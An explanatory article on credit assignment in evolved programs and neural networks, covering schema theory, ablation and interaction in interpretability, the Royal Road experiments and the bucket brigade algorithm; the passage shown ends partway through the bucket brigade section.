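# Credit assignment in evolved and learned programs: finding which parts are responsible for performance

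## What it means to credit part of a program

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a system contributed to the whole system's result. It comes up in computing whenever a program is produced by search or training instead of a programmer's plan. These processes keep whatever performs well, and performance is usually measured for the whole program, such as by its running time or the share of answers it gets right. Nobody designed the parts, so no specification explains what each one is for.

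The credit assignment problem arises in evolved programs, which come from repeated variation and selection, and in learned programs, which are neural networks whose behaviour depends on numerical weights adjusted during training. A component is any part of a program that might deserve credit, from a fragment of code to a single neuron. Fitness is the score an evaluator gives to a whole candidate program.

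### Evolved programs

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, traditionally strings of 0s and 1s. Suppose the task is to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable load. Each position in the string stands for one item, so 10110 packs items one, three and four. The evaluator adds up the values of the packed items, or returns 0 if the load is too big for the bag. The algorithm then picks parents, favouring high scores, and makes new candidates from them. Crossover joins parts of two parents. For example, cutting 10110 and 01101 after the second position and swapping the tails gives 10101 and 01110. Mutation flips an occasional bit at random. The evaluator scores the new candidates, a new generation forms, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or the algorithm reaches a preset limit.

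Even in this toy case, the fitness score doesn't show how much each part contributes. Adding an item with a value of 10 raises the score by 10 if the bag has room for it, but reduces the score to 0 if the bag is too full to hold it. The algorithm doesn't need to determine each item's contribution, because it copies from good candidates without separating their useful bits from their useless ones.

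Genetic programming runs the same cycle on programs, which it represents as trees. The expression (x × x) + 3 has the plus sign at the top and two branches below it, x × x and 3. Crossover swaps a branch of one tree with a branch of another. If the other parent is (x − 1) × y, swapping x × x for x − 1 produces (x − 1) + 3 and (x × x) × y. Fitness might be how closely a tree's output matches a list of known values. A branch's contribution to fitness now depends on the operations above it, so a branch that is multiplied by zero contributes nothing, whatever it computes.

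In more recent systems, a language model proposes the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of that name. Its controller draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from their code and scores. The model replies with passages of code to find and their replacements. The controller applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the child and stores the result. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), these edits respect the syntax and follow the logic of the parent, and are "not random character flips".

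Credit is hard to assign even when the edits are sensible. Novikov and colleagues print an example in which the program to improve is an image classifier. In one reply, the model expands the classifier from three processing blocks to six and replaces the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training, with a variant that penalises large weights. The reply includes a plausible reason for each change, but the model generated those reasons before either change was tested. The evaluator then tests a child program that contains both changes, so the score reflects only their combined effect.

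Evolved programs have also grown longer. FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines at most, while its successor AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. And in the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used for most of their mathematical problems, part of a program's score may be due to the programs that came before it. Each candidate is a search procedure with a fixed time budget, perhaps 100 seconds, and the evaluator judges it on whether it can improve the best object found so far, so a late candidate starts from what its predecessors achieved.

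### Learned programs

Most large language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network holds a vector, a list of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. An activation is the number or vector that a unit of the network outputs on a given input. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes all the activations in a layer as one point in a space with one dimension for each neuron in that layer.

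A standard layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). For each position in the text, an attention head computes how much weight to give the various positions and brings over a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands that position's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream, instead of overwriting the vector. The vector after any layer therefore equals the input vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added up to that point, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out for the whole network.

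The terms of that sum don't directly give each component's credit, because each component computes its term from a stream that already contains the terms of earlier layers. Deleting a head in layer 2 can change the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5, so the head's term in the sum is not the same as its effect on the answer.

Assigning credit also requires choosing the size of a part. A function is a natural unit of code because a programmer or language model gave it a name and a boundary. A neuron is a less natural unit of a network. Barez and colleagues explain that individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so credit given to such a neuron covers more than one job. Researchers therefore also work with learned features (patterns of activation that correspond to one concept) and circuits (subsets of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour).

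### During the search and after it

While a search is running, assigning credit to parts of a program helps decide what to keep and what to try next. After the search, it is supposed to explain why the finished program works.

Ordinary evolutionary search works without explicitly crediting parts of a program. *AGAR* (2026), a paper on applying reinforcement learning tools to program evolution, points out that the population contains information about which lines of descent are productive, but that nothing in the system estimates it. Lin, Nian and Fang (2026), in *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs*, observe that a language model proposing edits typically sees whole programs with an overall fitness for each, and has to compare the code to guess which earlier edits helped. Their system splits each program into its functions and top-level constants, notes which of these differ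 between parent and child, and records the change in every metric the evaluator reports. If an edit changed three functions, the system credits them jointly, since the evaluator ran only once.

The explanatory task starts from a finished run. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) lists several things that could produce the same best score: a new algorithmic structure, better constants in an old one, a recombination of ideas already in the language model, or overfitting to the evaluator. To tell these apart, the researchers intervene in recorded runs, for instance by removing a component or retuning its constants.

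These occasions call for different standards of proof. Credit assigned during a search is a prediction about the next edit, which the evaluator will soon test anyway. A rough guide that beats guessing can therefore be worth computing even if many of its individual predictions are wrong. An explanation of a finished program isn't automatically corrected in this way, but the program no longer changes, so an investigator can do as many extra runs as resources allow.

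Both tasks concern the parts of a program. Temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning, as *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it, instead concerns a sequence of actions, such as the moves in a chess game where the only reward comes at the end.

### Four questions about a part

Suppose a program has three parts, A, B and C. It scores 60 if it has C and at least one of A and B, and 0 otherwise. A and B might be routines that each find candidate answers, and C might format an answer and print it.

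| Parts present | Score | Loss from the full program |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 |
| B, C (A removed) | 60 | 0 |
| A, C (B removed) | 60 | 0 |
| A, B (C removed) | 0 | 60 |
| C only | 0 | 60 |
| A only | 0 | 60 |
| B only | 0 | 60 |
| None | 0 | 60 |

Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it. The test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising the part and measuring again. By this test, C is necessary. Neither A nor B is necessary on its own, but the pair is, because removing both lowers performance by 60. A group of parts can therefore be necessary even when no single part in it is.

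A part is sufficient, by contrast, if the behaviour occurs when only that part is active. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a network that generates protein sequences, tests this directly by setting the output of every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. In the three-part program, no single part is sufficient, but A and C together are, and so are B and C. The verdict depends on what else the investigator leaves running. If A is still active, restoring C brings back the whole 60, and a careless report could call C sufficient.

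Removing A does not lower the program's score, and A scores nothing when run alone, so these two tests cannot distinguish it from a part that does nothing. An investigator who deleted every part with these results would delete both A and B, and the program would stop working.

Asking what share of the score is due to a part means dividing the 60 points among the parts, and the table alone doesn't determine how. Crediting each part with the loss caused by removing it gives C all 60 points and A and B none, which is odd because C alone scores 0. Crediting each part with the gain when it is added makes the result depend on the order. If the parts are added in the order A, B, C, the score jumps when C is added, but in the order C, A, B, it jumps when A is added. Any division needs a rule for handling the order, and one such rule is the Shapley value, which averages a part's contribution over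 every order. Showing that a part is necessary also doesn't settle its share, so C can be strictly necessary without being responsible for the whole score.

Crossover copies part of one program into another in the hope that it will help there too. Adding A to a program that has C but lacks B raises the score from 0 to 60, but adding it to a program that already has B and C, or to one without C, changes nothing. A high score for A in one host is therefore weak evidence about its effect in another, unless the two hosts are similar in the relevant respects. Published figures on transfer often don't measure this effect. Lin and colleagues, who evolved programs that retrieve and rank documents, ran the finished programs unchanged on other subject areas. The programs kept 90% of the score achieved by evolving directly on the new area, compared with 79% for programs from the search system they had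 built on. That is a respectable result, but it is for whole programs on new tasks. Finding out whether one function would help an unrelated program requires inserting it into that program and testing it there.

### Interaction and redundancy

All four questions would be easy if every part added a fixed amount to the score. The difficulty is interaction: the effect of one component depends on which others are present. Geneticists call the same thing epistasis. Write f for the score of a set of parts. With C in place, the interaction between A and B is

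f(A, B, C) − f(A, C) − f(B, C) + f(C) = 60 − 60 − 60 + 0 = −60.

Adding either A or B to C is worth 60, but adding both is also worth only 60, so the interaction between A and B is 60 − 120 = −60. A negative interaction indicates redundancy, where two or more components can do the same job and losing one makes little difference. A and C show the opposite pattern. Without B, their interaction is 60 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +60, because neither is useful without the other. With B present, it drops to 0, so the interaction between two parts can depend on a third.

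Real networks show both patterns. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines a small transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in physics experiments. The study rebuilt a circuit of six attention heads one head at a time and measured how well the network told the classes apart using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the fifth head raised the AUC from 0.909 to 0.947, and the paper's interpretation is that this head works only when the previous four are present. The numbers fit that interpretation, but a single ordering can't establish it. One would also want to see the head added to a circuit without the other four.

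The best-known case of redundancy is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "Anna". Three attention heads, the name movers, do most of the copying of the name to the output. Eight more are documented backups that take over when those three are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measured how well different methods pick out those eight from the remaining heads. Ablating one head at a time in the intact network scored 0.603 on the same AUC scale, not much better than guessing. A method that compares the intact network with the network without the three name movers scored 0.941. The name movers must be identified before this method can be used, so it can find substitutes for a known part but can't discover that part itself.

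## Schema theory: credit from the spread of fragments in a population

Evolutionary search copies whatever fragments high-scoring candidates contain, so some fragments become common over the generations and others die out. A fragment's spread therefore seems to measure its worth. John Holland formalized this idea mathematically in 1975, and much of the later debate over his theory is about whether spread is a sound measure of worth.

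### Schemata

A schema is a template written with the symbols 0, 1 and \*, where \* matches either value. In the bag-packing problem, where each position stands for an item, 1\*1\*\* covers every load that includes items one and three. It matches 10110 and 10101 but not 01101. The order of a schema is its number of fixed positions, here two. Its defining length is the distance from the first fixed position to the last, also two here. This is the number of places where a crossover cut can separate the first and last fixed positions.

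Any string of length ℓ matches 2^ℓ schemata, because each position can either keep its value or become a \*. Scoring one five-item load therefore gives a little information about 32 schemata at once, which Holland called implicit parallelism.

The fitness of a schema is the average fitness of the strings in the current population that match it. Suppose the five items are worth 10, 3, 8, 6 and 2, and the population consists of 10110, 10101, 01101 and 00010, with scores of 24, 20, 13 and 6. The two strings that match 1\*1\*\* average 22, against a population average of 15.75, so the schema's relative fitness is about 1.4. But items one and three are worth only 18 together. The other 4 points are the average contribution of item four, which is in the first string, and item five, which is in the second, so a schema also gets credit for whatever else its matching strings contain.

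### Holland's theorem

The schema theorem predicts how many copies of a schema the next generation will contain. White (2014), in *An Overview of Schema Theory*, gives a version for one-point crossover, selection in proportion to fitness, and mutation of individual bits:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) × f(H, t)/f̄(t) × (1 − p_c × d(H)/(ℓ − 1)) × (1 − p_m)^o(H)

The left side is the expected number of strings matching schema H in generation t+1. On the right, m(H, t) is the number in generation t. The ratio f(H, t)/f̄(t) is the schema's relative fitness, which appears because selection copies strings in proportion to their scores.

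The next factor is the chance that crossover, which happens with probability p_c, does not cut the string between the schema's outermost fixed positions. A string of length ℓ has ℓ − 1 places to cut, and the schema's defining length, d(H), is the number of them that lie between those positions. The last factor is the chance that mutation, which flips each bit with probability p_m, changes none of the o(H) fixed positions.

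If a schema of order 3 has 10 copies and a relative fitness of 1.2, selection alone would raise the count to 12. With a mutation rate of 0.01, each copy has a 0.99³, or about 0.970, chance of surviving mutation. With a crossover rate of 0.7 and strings of length 21, its chance of surviving crossover depends on the schema's defining length.

| Defining length | Crossover factor | Expected copies, at least |
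|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.895 | 10.4 |
| 4 | 0.860 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 0.825 | 9.6 |
| 18 | 0.370 | 4.3 |

With these settings, the theorem guarantees growth only up to a defining length of 4. All four schemata have the same fitness and order, so the differences come entirely from how far apart their fixed positions are. The claim that genetic algorithms favour short schemata comes from this effect.

The result is an inequality because Holland counted only the damage that crossover does, and he overestimated it. A cut between the fixed positions does no harm if the other parent supplies the same values at the positions it replaces. Crossover can also assemble the schema from two parents that each have half of it. So the true expectation is at least 4.3 and could be well above it.

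The common summary of the theorem, "short, fit schemata grow exponentially", holds only while a schema's relative fitness stays constant. To keep multiplying by 1.04 every generation, a schema has to keep a relative fitness of 1.2. It can't do so indefinitely, because as it spreads, the population's average fitness rises towards its own. Selection also changes which strings carry the schema, and so changes its measured fitness. White lists this problem among the standard criticisms of the theorem, along with the fact that a lower bound on an expectation is of little use more than one generation ahead.

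### The building block hypothesis

The schema theorem describes how the number of copies of a schema changes between generations. Holland also wanted to explain how a genetic algorithm finds good solutions. The proposed explanation is the building block hypothesis, where a building block is a short, low-order schema with above-average fitness. According to the hypothesis, good genetic algorithms find these blocks in different strings and combine them into better solutions. White points out that the schema theorem doesn't directly support this, because it doesn't describe how crossover builds anything from the blocks.

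Critics have often attacked a stronger claim under the same name, which White calls the static building block hypothesis. Each way of filling a fixed set of positions defines a class of strings, such as 0\*\* and 1\*\* for the first bit of a three-bit string. The static hypothesis predicts that the algorithm will converge to the class with the best average fitness over all its possible strings, including those that have never appeared in the population.

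A small example shows how this can fail. Suppose 111 scores 10, every other string starting with 1 scores 0, and every string starting with 0 scores 3. Over all strings, 1\*\* averages 2.5 and 0\*\* averages 3, so the static hypothesis favours 0\*\*. But as selection makes 111 more common among strings starting with 1, the average for 1\*\* in the population rises towards 10. The algorithm responds to this population average, which selection has biased, rather than to the average over all strings.

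White considers the static version far too strong, and the ordinary version vague enough that some interpretation of it may be true. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) criticizes the hypothesis more strongly, arguing that it depends on unacceptably strong assumptions about how fitness is distributed over the possible strings, and that the designers of so-called competent genetic algorithms have adopted most of these assumptions.

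### Why growth does not measure search

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, raised the more basic objection that predictions of schema growth, even if all correct, have no bearing on whether the search is going well.

His argument uses an equation that George Price published in 1970 for population genetics. Choose any measurable property of an individual and call it F. It could be height, fitness, or a 1 for strings that match a certain schema and a 0 for the rest. For a pair of parents j and k, let φ(j, k) be the expected value of F among their offspring. Then the average of F in the next generation is

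F̄′ = φ̄ + Cov[φ(j, k), f(j) f(k)/f̄²]

The first term, φ̄, is the average value the property would have in the offspring if parents mated at random without selection. The second is the covariance between the parents' fitness and the property in their offspring. Selection changes a property only to the extent that fitter parents have offspring with more of it.

If F marks which individuals belong to a schema, Price's equation leads to the schema theorem. To study performance, Altenberg instead let F mark the individuals whose fitness exceeds a threshold, so F̄ is the share of the population above it. The two choices give independently defined covariances, and one can be large in a population when the other is not.

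Altenberg's example is a needle in a haystack, a problem in which one string has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Suppose that in a population of 100 strings, 10 are copies of the needle and score 10, and the other 90 score 1. A short schema taken from the needle matches those 10 and, by chance, 10 others. The strings that match it average 5.5, against a population average of 1.9, so selection raises the schema's share from 20% to 58%, as the schema theorem predicts. But putting the schema into a new string raises that string's score only if all the remaining bits also match the needle. Altenberg also considers fitness values drawn at random from a distribution with a very long tail, where there are needles of every size. Schemata still grow as the theorem predicts, but the algorithm does no better than random search.

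What would make the search better than random? Altenberg derived what he called the "missing" schema theorem to answer this for crossover. Every crossover event r divides the positions into two sets, one from each parent, so a string x consists of two complementary schemata with fitnesses f₀ and f₁. If the population has no existing correlations between the two sets, the change in the share of strings above the threshold is

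F̄′ − F̄ = Σ R(r) × Cov[F(x), f₀ f₁/f̄²]

where R(r) is the probability of the event r and the sum runs over all such events. When the two sets are already correlated, a further term accounts for the combinations that crossover breaks up. The covariance is positive if joining fit schemata tends to produce fit strings. This is the assumption that people had been reading into the original theorem, and whether it holds depends on the problem and on how crossover divides the string.

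Crediting a fragment with the average score of the strings that carry it can fail with only two parts. Let the left half of a string be A or a and the right half B or b, with all four combinations equally common. Suppose AB scores 1, Ab and aB score 3, and ab scores 0. The population averages 1.75, while carriers of A average 2, as do carriers of B. After one generation of selection with crossover in every mating, A and B have each grown from 50% to 57%, in line with their averages. But the share of strings scoring 3 has fallen slightly, from 50% to 49%, because crossover keeps joining A to B. Each half's average is accurate for the mix of partners it had in the original population, but it doesn't reflect how badly A and B score together.

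One-point crossover can cut a string of length ℓ in only ℓ − 1 places, so only schemata that begin or end at a cut enter the formula in Altenberg's theorem. For strings of length 21, there are about 4.2 million such schemata, compared with about 10.5 billion if crossover can take any set of positions from either parent. Altenberg suggests calculating the contribution of each kind of cut and making the harmful ones rarer, which a designer could do in principle.

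### Counting what crossover creates

Holland's inequality ignores the schemata that crossover puts together. Stephens and Waelbroeck (1997), in *Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks*, replaced it with an exact equation. Let P(H, t) be the share of the population that matches H, and let P′(H, t) be the share after selection, which is P(H, t) multiplied by relative fitness. After crossover, the expected share is

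P_c(H, t) = P′(H, t) − p_c/(ℓ − 1) × Σ [P′(H, t) − P′(H_L, t) P′(H_R, t)]

The sum runs over the d(H) cuts that fall inside the schema. For each cut, H_L and H_R are the parts of the schema to the left and right of the cut. The product P′(H_L, t) P′(H_R, t) is the chance of picking one parent with the left part and another with the right part. If that product is bigger than the share of parents with the whole schema, crossover at that cut makes more copies of the schema than it breaks.

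Mutation then acts on the result:

P(H, t+1) = (1 − p_m)^o(H) × P_c(H, t) + Σ M(G→H) × P_c(G, t)

Here G ranges over the schemata with the same fixed positions as H but different values in them, and M(G→H) is the chance that mutation turns G into H.

These equations can reverse the preference for short schemata. Suppose a random starting population of eight-bit strings, scored one point for every 1, undergoes crossover in every mating and no mutation. A quarter of the population matches the schema 1\*\*\*\*\*\*1, which has a 1 at each end. Matching strings average 5 points, compared with 4 for the whole population, so selection raises their share to 31.25%. Strings with a 1 at one given end average 4.5 points, so selection raises their share to 56.25%. Every crossover cut falls between the two ends, so each offspring gets its ends from different parents, and the schema's exact share after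 crossover is 56.25% of 56.25%, or 31.64%. Holland's bound for the same schema is zero because it assumes that every cut destroys the schema.

For two adjacent 1s, only one cut in seven falls between them, so the gain from crossover is a seventh as large and the share is 31.31%. The long schema does slightly better because selection tends to leave good bits in different strings, and crossover more often combines those at distant positions.

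Stephens and Waelbroeck define effective fitness as the fitness a schema would need for selection alone to produce its actual growth:

P(H, t+1) = f_eff(H, t)/f̄(t) × P(H, t)

In the eight-bit example, both schemata have an ordinary fitness of 5, but their effective fitnesses are about 5.06 for the long one and 5.01 for the short one. The gap between ordinary and effective fitness can be far larger. Suppose a string scores 1 if its first and last bits are equal and 0 if they differ, and crossover happens in every mating. Half of the steady-state population then scores 0. Selection removes these strings in every generation, but crossing a string that has 1s at both ends with one that has 0s at both ends produces two more.

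Stephens, Waelbroeck and Aguirre, in *Schemata as Building Blocks*, tested the theory on the eight-bit problem with a population of 5,000, averaging over 30 runs. They followed pairs of 1s at every possible distance. With crossover, pairs became more common the farther apart their 1s were, while without it distance made essentially no difference. In the early generations, the effective fitness of the longest pairs was about 1% higher than that of the shortest. This difference matches the calculation above for the first generation and was about 20 times the size of the fluctuations without crossover. After about six generations, the advantage passed to the shorter pairs and the curves began to converge.

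They then changed the scoring. A moderate bonus for 1s that were close together only cancelled the effect of crossover. Short schemata did gain an advantage when all 28 pairs of positions were "deceptive", meaning that a pair of 1s scored best but a pair of 0s scored second best, so a single 1 scored worse than none.

Stephens and Waelbroeck's result refutes the claim that genetic algorithms have a general preference for short schemata, which came from counting the schemata that crossover destroys and ignoring those it creates. These runs don't establish that genetic algorithms usually favour long schemata, because the problem has only eight bits and a population of 5,000 almost removes the effects of chance. Stephens and Waelbroeck also note that one can always invent a problem that rewards bits for being close together.

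The exact equation preserves one part of the building block idea. Each schema comes from shorter ones, which come from shorter ones still, down to single bits that crossover can't cut. But this is true of every schema, whether or not it is fit.

### Fragments of program trees

Fragments are easier to track in bit strings than in programs because positions correspond from one string to the next. In genetic programming, candidates are trees of varying size and shape, so a fragment may appear anywhere. White's survey describes how researchers dealt with this problem.

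John Koza, who popularised genetic programming, defined a schema as the set of all trees that contain certain subtrees. Una-May O'Reilly and Franz Oppacher extended this to fragments with wild cards, written #, that match any subtree. The fragment x − # occurs once in (x − 1) × y but twice in (x − 1) × (x − y), so a schema can have more copies than there are programs containing it. Order and defining length are also ambiguous, since they depend on which occurrence one measures. O'Reilly and Oppacher still proved a schema theorem, but its bound is loose because they had to use the worst disruption probability found in any program in the population.

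In 1997, Justinian Rosca and, separately, Riccardo Poli and William Langdon solved the counting problem by anchoring the fragment at the root of the tree, so that each program matches it at most once. Rosca kept the wild card for whole subtrees, so # + 3 matches every program that adds 3 to something. Poli and Langdon used a symbol, =, that stands for exactly one node. Their schema (= × x) + 3 matches (x × x) + 3 and (y × x) + 3 but no program of a different size or shape.

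Anchoring means that a useful routine that works equally well in several places is counted as several fragments instead of one. In Rosca's theorem, the chance that a fragment is disrupted is proportional to its order, the number of fixed symbols it contains, divided by the size of the program it sits in. Three fixed symbols make up 30% of a ten-node program but 3% of a hundred-node one. Padding a program therefore protects the fragment, even if the added code never affects the output.

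O'Reilly and Oppacher doubted that building blocks exist in genetic programming. A fragment can survive crossover while its instance changes, because its wild cards now hold different code. They also objected that the behaviour of a run varies over time in ways the theorem can't capture, and that genetic programming doesn't control program size even though size strongly affects performance.

Poli's later work answered the mathematical side of this. He combined the two wild cards in "hyperschemata" and obtained exact equations for trees. In the simplest case, the algorithm lines up two parents from the root, finds the region where their shapes agree, and picks a crossover point there. The equation sums over all pairs of parents and all such points, counting the cases where one parent supplies the part of the schema below the point and the other supplies the rest. In 2003, Poli and Nicholas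 McPhee extended the equations to almost every kind of crossover that swaps subtrees. White considers the main criticisms resolved, including the complaint that the theorem could not apply over successive generations, but he notes that exact models are usually huge and hard to compute.

Poli used his equations to argue that building blocks do exist in genetic programming. But in a 1998 experiment, he and Langdon had recorded every schema in a population along with its fitness, and found that the supposed building blocks rose and fell in number instead of growing exponentially. They suggested that chance in a small population might explain this, and that tracking pieces of code that do the same job, even when they are written differently, might work better. An exact equation for the number of copies doesn't remove either difficulty, because it predicts an average over possible runs and treats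 x + x and 2 × x as unrelated.

### The Royal Road

In the early 1990s, in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed simple problems with known features to work out why a genetic algorithm performs as it does. These problems ought to have suited the building block hypothesis perfectly. The designers fixed the credit due to every component in advance.

The R1 problem uses strings of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scores 8 points if all its bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the best string scores 64. Each complete block is a short schema with high fitness, and the scores of complete blocks add together. The researchers expected crossover to combine the blocks quickly. They expected hill climbing, which changes one string a bit at a time, to do badly, because seven of the eight steps towards a new block don't raise the score.

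Mitchell, Holland and Forrest's *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* reports results over 200 runs. Steepest-ascent hill climbing tries every single-bit change and takes the best improvement, while next-ascent hill climbing takes the first improvement it finds. Random-mutation hill climbing flips one random bit and keeps the change unless the score drops.

| Method | Mean evaluations to find the best string |
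|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Never found within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Never found within 256,000 |

The simplest method beat the genetic algorithm by a factor of ten. It has an advantage over the other two hill climbers because it accepts changes that leave the score the same. An incomplete block can therefore change at random until it reaches all 1s, after which the algorithm rejects any flip that would break it. A calculation based on this process predicts 6,549 evaluations, close to the observed figure.

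The genetic algorithm was slow at least partly because of hitchhiking. When a string completes a block, selection copies the whole string, including the 0s in its other blocks. Crossover can separate the block from those 0s, but rarely from the nearest ones. Only one of the 63 possible cut points lies between the last bit of block one and the first bit of block two. The 0s therefore spread along with the block, and strings with 1s in those positions die out before those 1s can be used.

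Schema fitness, the theory's measure of credit, can't detect this. Suppose 30 of 100 strings have completed block one and one other block, for a score of 16, and all 30 have a 0 in position nine, the first bit of block two. The other 70 have one complete block and score 8, and half of them have a 0 in position nine. Strings with a 0 there average 11.7 points, and strings with a 1 average 8. The 0 therefore has the higher schema fitness, and selection raises its share from 65% to 73%, even though it adds nothing to any string's score and a string needs a 1 there to reach the maximum.

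As a benchmark, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time and copies any new complete block into a saved string. On R1, their formula gives an average of about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth of what random-mutation hill climbing needs. No real algorithm can do this, because it requires a list of the right blocks from the start. But the analysis shows that combining blocks would be fast if the search could identify them and keep sampling every part of the string independently.

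To get closer to this ideal, the researchers designed R3, which separates the blocks with stretches of 24 bits that have no effect on fitness. They also used a population of 2,000 and a scoring rule that weakens selection. In preliminary runs, hitchhiking fell significantly, and the population kept examples of all eight blocks throughout. That fits the explanation, but they changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change helped.

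Another variant, R4, has sixteen blocks and gives extra credit for completing certain groups of them. Here the genetic algorithm finally outperformed random-mutation hill climbing. It reached the second and third of four levels much faster, and reached the third about twice as often, though neither method reached the fourth within a million evaluations. In *Fitness Landscapes*, their summary of the work, Mitchell and Forrest conclude that the building block hypothesis alone is not enough to predict which problems suit a genetic algorithm. Selection has to be strong enough to preserve a block but slow enough that neighbouring bits don't take over the population along with it.

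Hitchhiking may not fully explain the genetic algorithm's failure on R1. Howard and Sheppard (2004) note that researchers have offered several explanations, and they built a detailed probabilistic model of the search to re-examine the failure. Genetic algorithms can also fail to beat simpler methods on problems that aren't artificial. Juels and Wattenberg, in *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, found that simple hill climbing matched or beat the genetic algorithms designed for a job-scheduling problem and for one of Koza's test problems, learning an 11-input logic function. A good score from a genetic algorithm is therefore weak evidence that it succeeded by combining building blocks.

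### A crossover partner with nothing to offer

The "headless chicken" test checks more directly whether combining fragments from two parents helps. It runs the same algorithm with the same crossover, but replaces one parent with a new random individual. The child still receives new material, but that material has not been through selection.

On R1, a parent from the population might bring a complete block that the other parent lacks. A random string has only a 1 in 256 chance of containing that block. If normal crossover is finding and combining blocks, it should do much better than crossover with random strings. If the two perform equally well, crossover is acting as a large mutation, and the fragments that have spread through the population are no more useful in crossover than random ones.

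However, normal crossover could win simply because it makes smaller changes. Late in a run, the members of a population are often nearly identical, so crossing two of them changes very little, while crossing one with a random string may wreck it. A tie is also hard to interpret if hitchhiking has already eliminated the blocks that crossover would have combined. The test also compares whole runs, so it can't identify which fragment was worth passing on.

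### From spread to contribution

When a fragment spreads under selection, its carriers have usually been leaving more offspring than average. That makes it a reasonable candidate for credit, but to know whether the fragment caused the success, one needs to know how its carriers would have done without it. (Where a language model writes the edits, a fragment can also become common simply because the model tends to write it.)

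Crossover provides some of this comparison automatically, because each time it moves a fragment into a different string, the fragment is tested in a new background. A fragment that has spread through many unrelated backgrounds therefore has a stronger claim to credit than one that has multiplied only within a single line of descent, always with the same neighbours. Altenberg discusses an extreme case, "simulated crossover", which builds each child by drawing every bit independently from the population that survives selection. Particular bits no longer stay together across generations, so a bit can't hitchhike for long on the success of others. He speculates that this makes the population resemble a balanced experiment, from which one could estimate the effects of separate bits and their interactions.

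Even then, the estimate is an average over that population. For example, the three-part program scores 60 if it has C and at least one of A and B. In a population where every program has C and 10% have B, adding A to a program that lacks it raises the score by an average of 54. If 90% have B, the average is 6. The same code for A could therefore spread rapidly in the first population and barely at all in the second.

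## Scoring components while the search runs

In an evolving population, a component gets credit only indirectly, through the number of copies it leaves. A search can instead keep an explicit score for each component and use these scores to decide what to try next. The evaluator still scores only whole programs, so every such method needs a rule for deriving component scores from program scores.

### The bucket brigade

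Holland's classifier systems are programs made of many if-then rules. A rule's condition matches messages from the environment or from other rules, and its action posts a new message or does something in the environment. Reward may arrive only after a long series of rules has fired, so the system needs a way to credit the early rules that made the later ones possible. Because the rules act in sequence, crediting them is also a temporal credit assignment problem.

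*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes the algorithm as a kind of market. Each rule has a strength, a running estimate of its usefulness. When several rules match, each bids a small fraction of its strength, with more specific rules bidding more, and the highest bidders fire. The algorithm subtracts each winner's bid from its strength and adds it to the strength of the rules that sent the messages the winner matched. Rules that are active when a reward arrives share it. A rule therefore grows stronger if it receives more from the rules after it than it bid.

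*Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) uses a simpler version in which one rule fires at a time and every bid is 10% of the rule's strength. Suppose R1, R2 and R3 always fire in that order, each starts with a strength of 100, and R3 receives 10% of a reward of 500.

| Repetitions | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
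| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The first time through, R3 pays 10 and receives 50, while R1 and R2 each pay 10 and receive 10. The second time, R3 bids 14, so R2 makes a profit of 4. R1 makes no profit until the third time, when it gains only 0.4.

All three strengths approach 500. R3 gets halfway there after 7 repetitions, but R1 needs 27, and the first rule in a chain of eight would need 77. These counts assume that the chain fires without a break every time, which is unlikely while the system is still learning which rules to fire.

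To reduce this delay, Holland proposed a "bridging" rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as going home. Because the rule is active when the reward arrives, it gains strength immediately. The next time the plan starts, it passes some of that strength to the rule that started the plan. But the system must first discover such a bridging rule. *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System* (Wilson, 1987) instead proposed a hierarchy of modules, which keeps every chain short even when the whole sequence of actions is long.

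The bucket brigade can also credit the wrong rule. In one of Grefenstette's examples, the system chooses between rules R4 and R5. R5 leads to a reward of 300, while R4 leads to a state where R6 fires and the reward is 0. But R6 also fires in another state, where it earns 1,000, so its strength stays high and its bids keep R4 strong. After 1,000 episodes, R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 only 300, and the system was choosing R4 more often.

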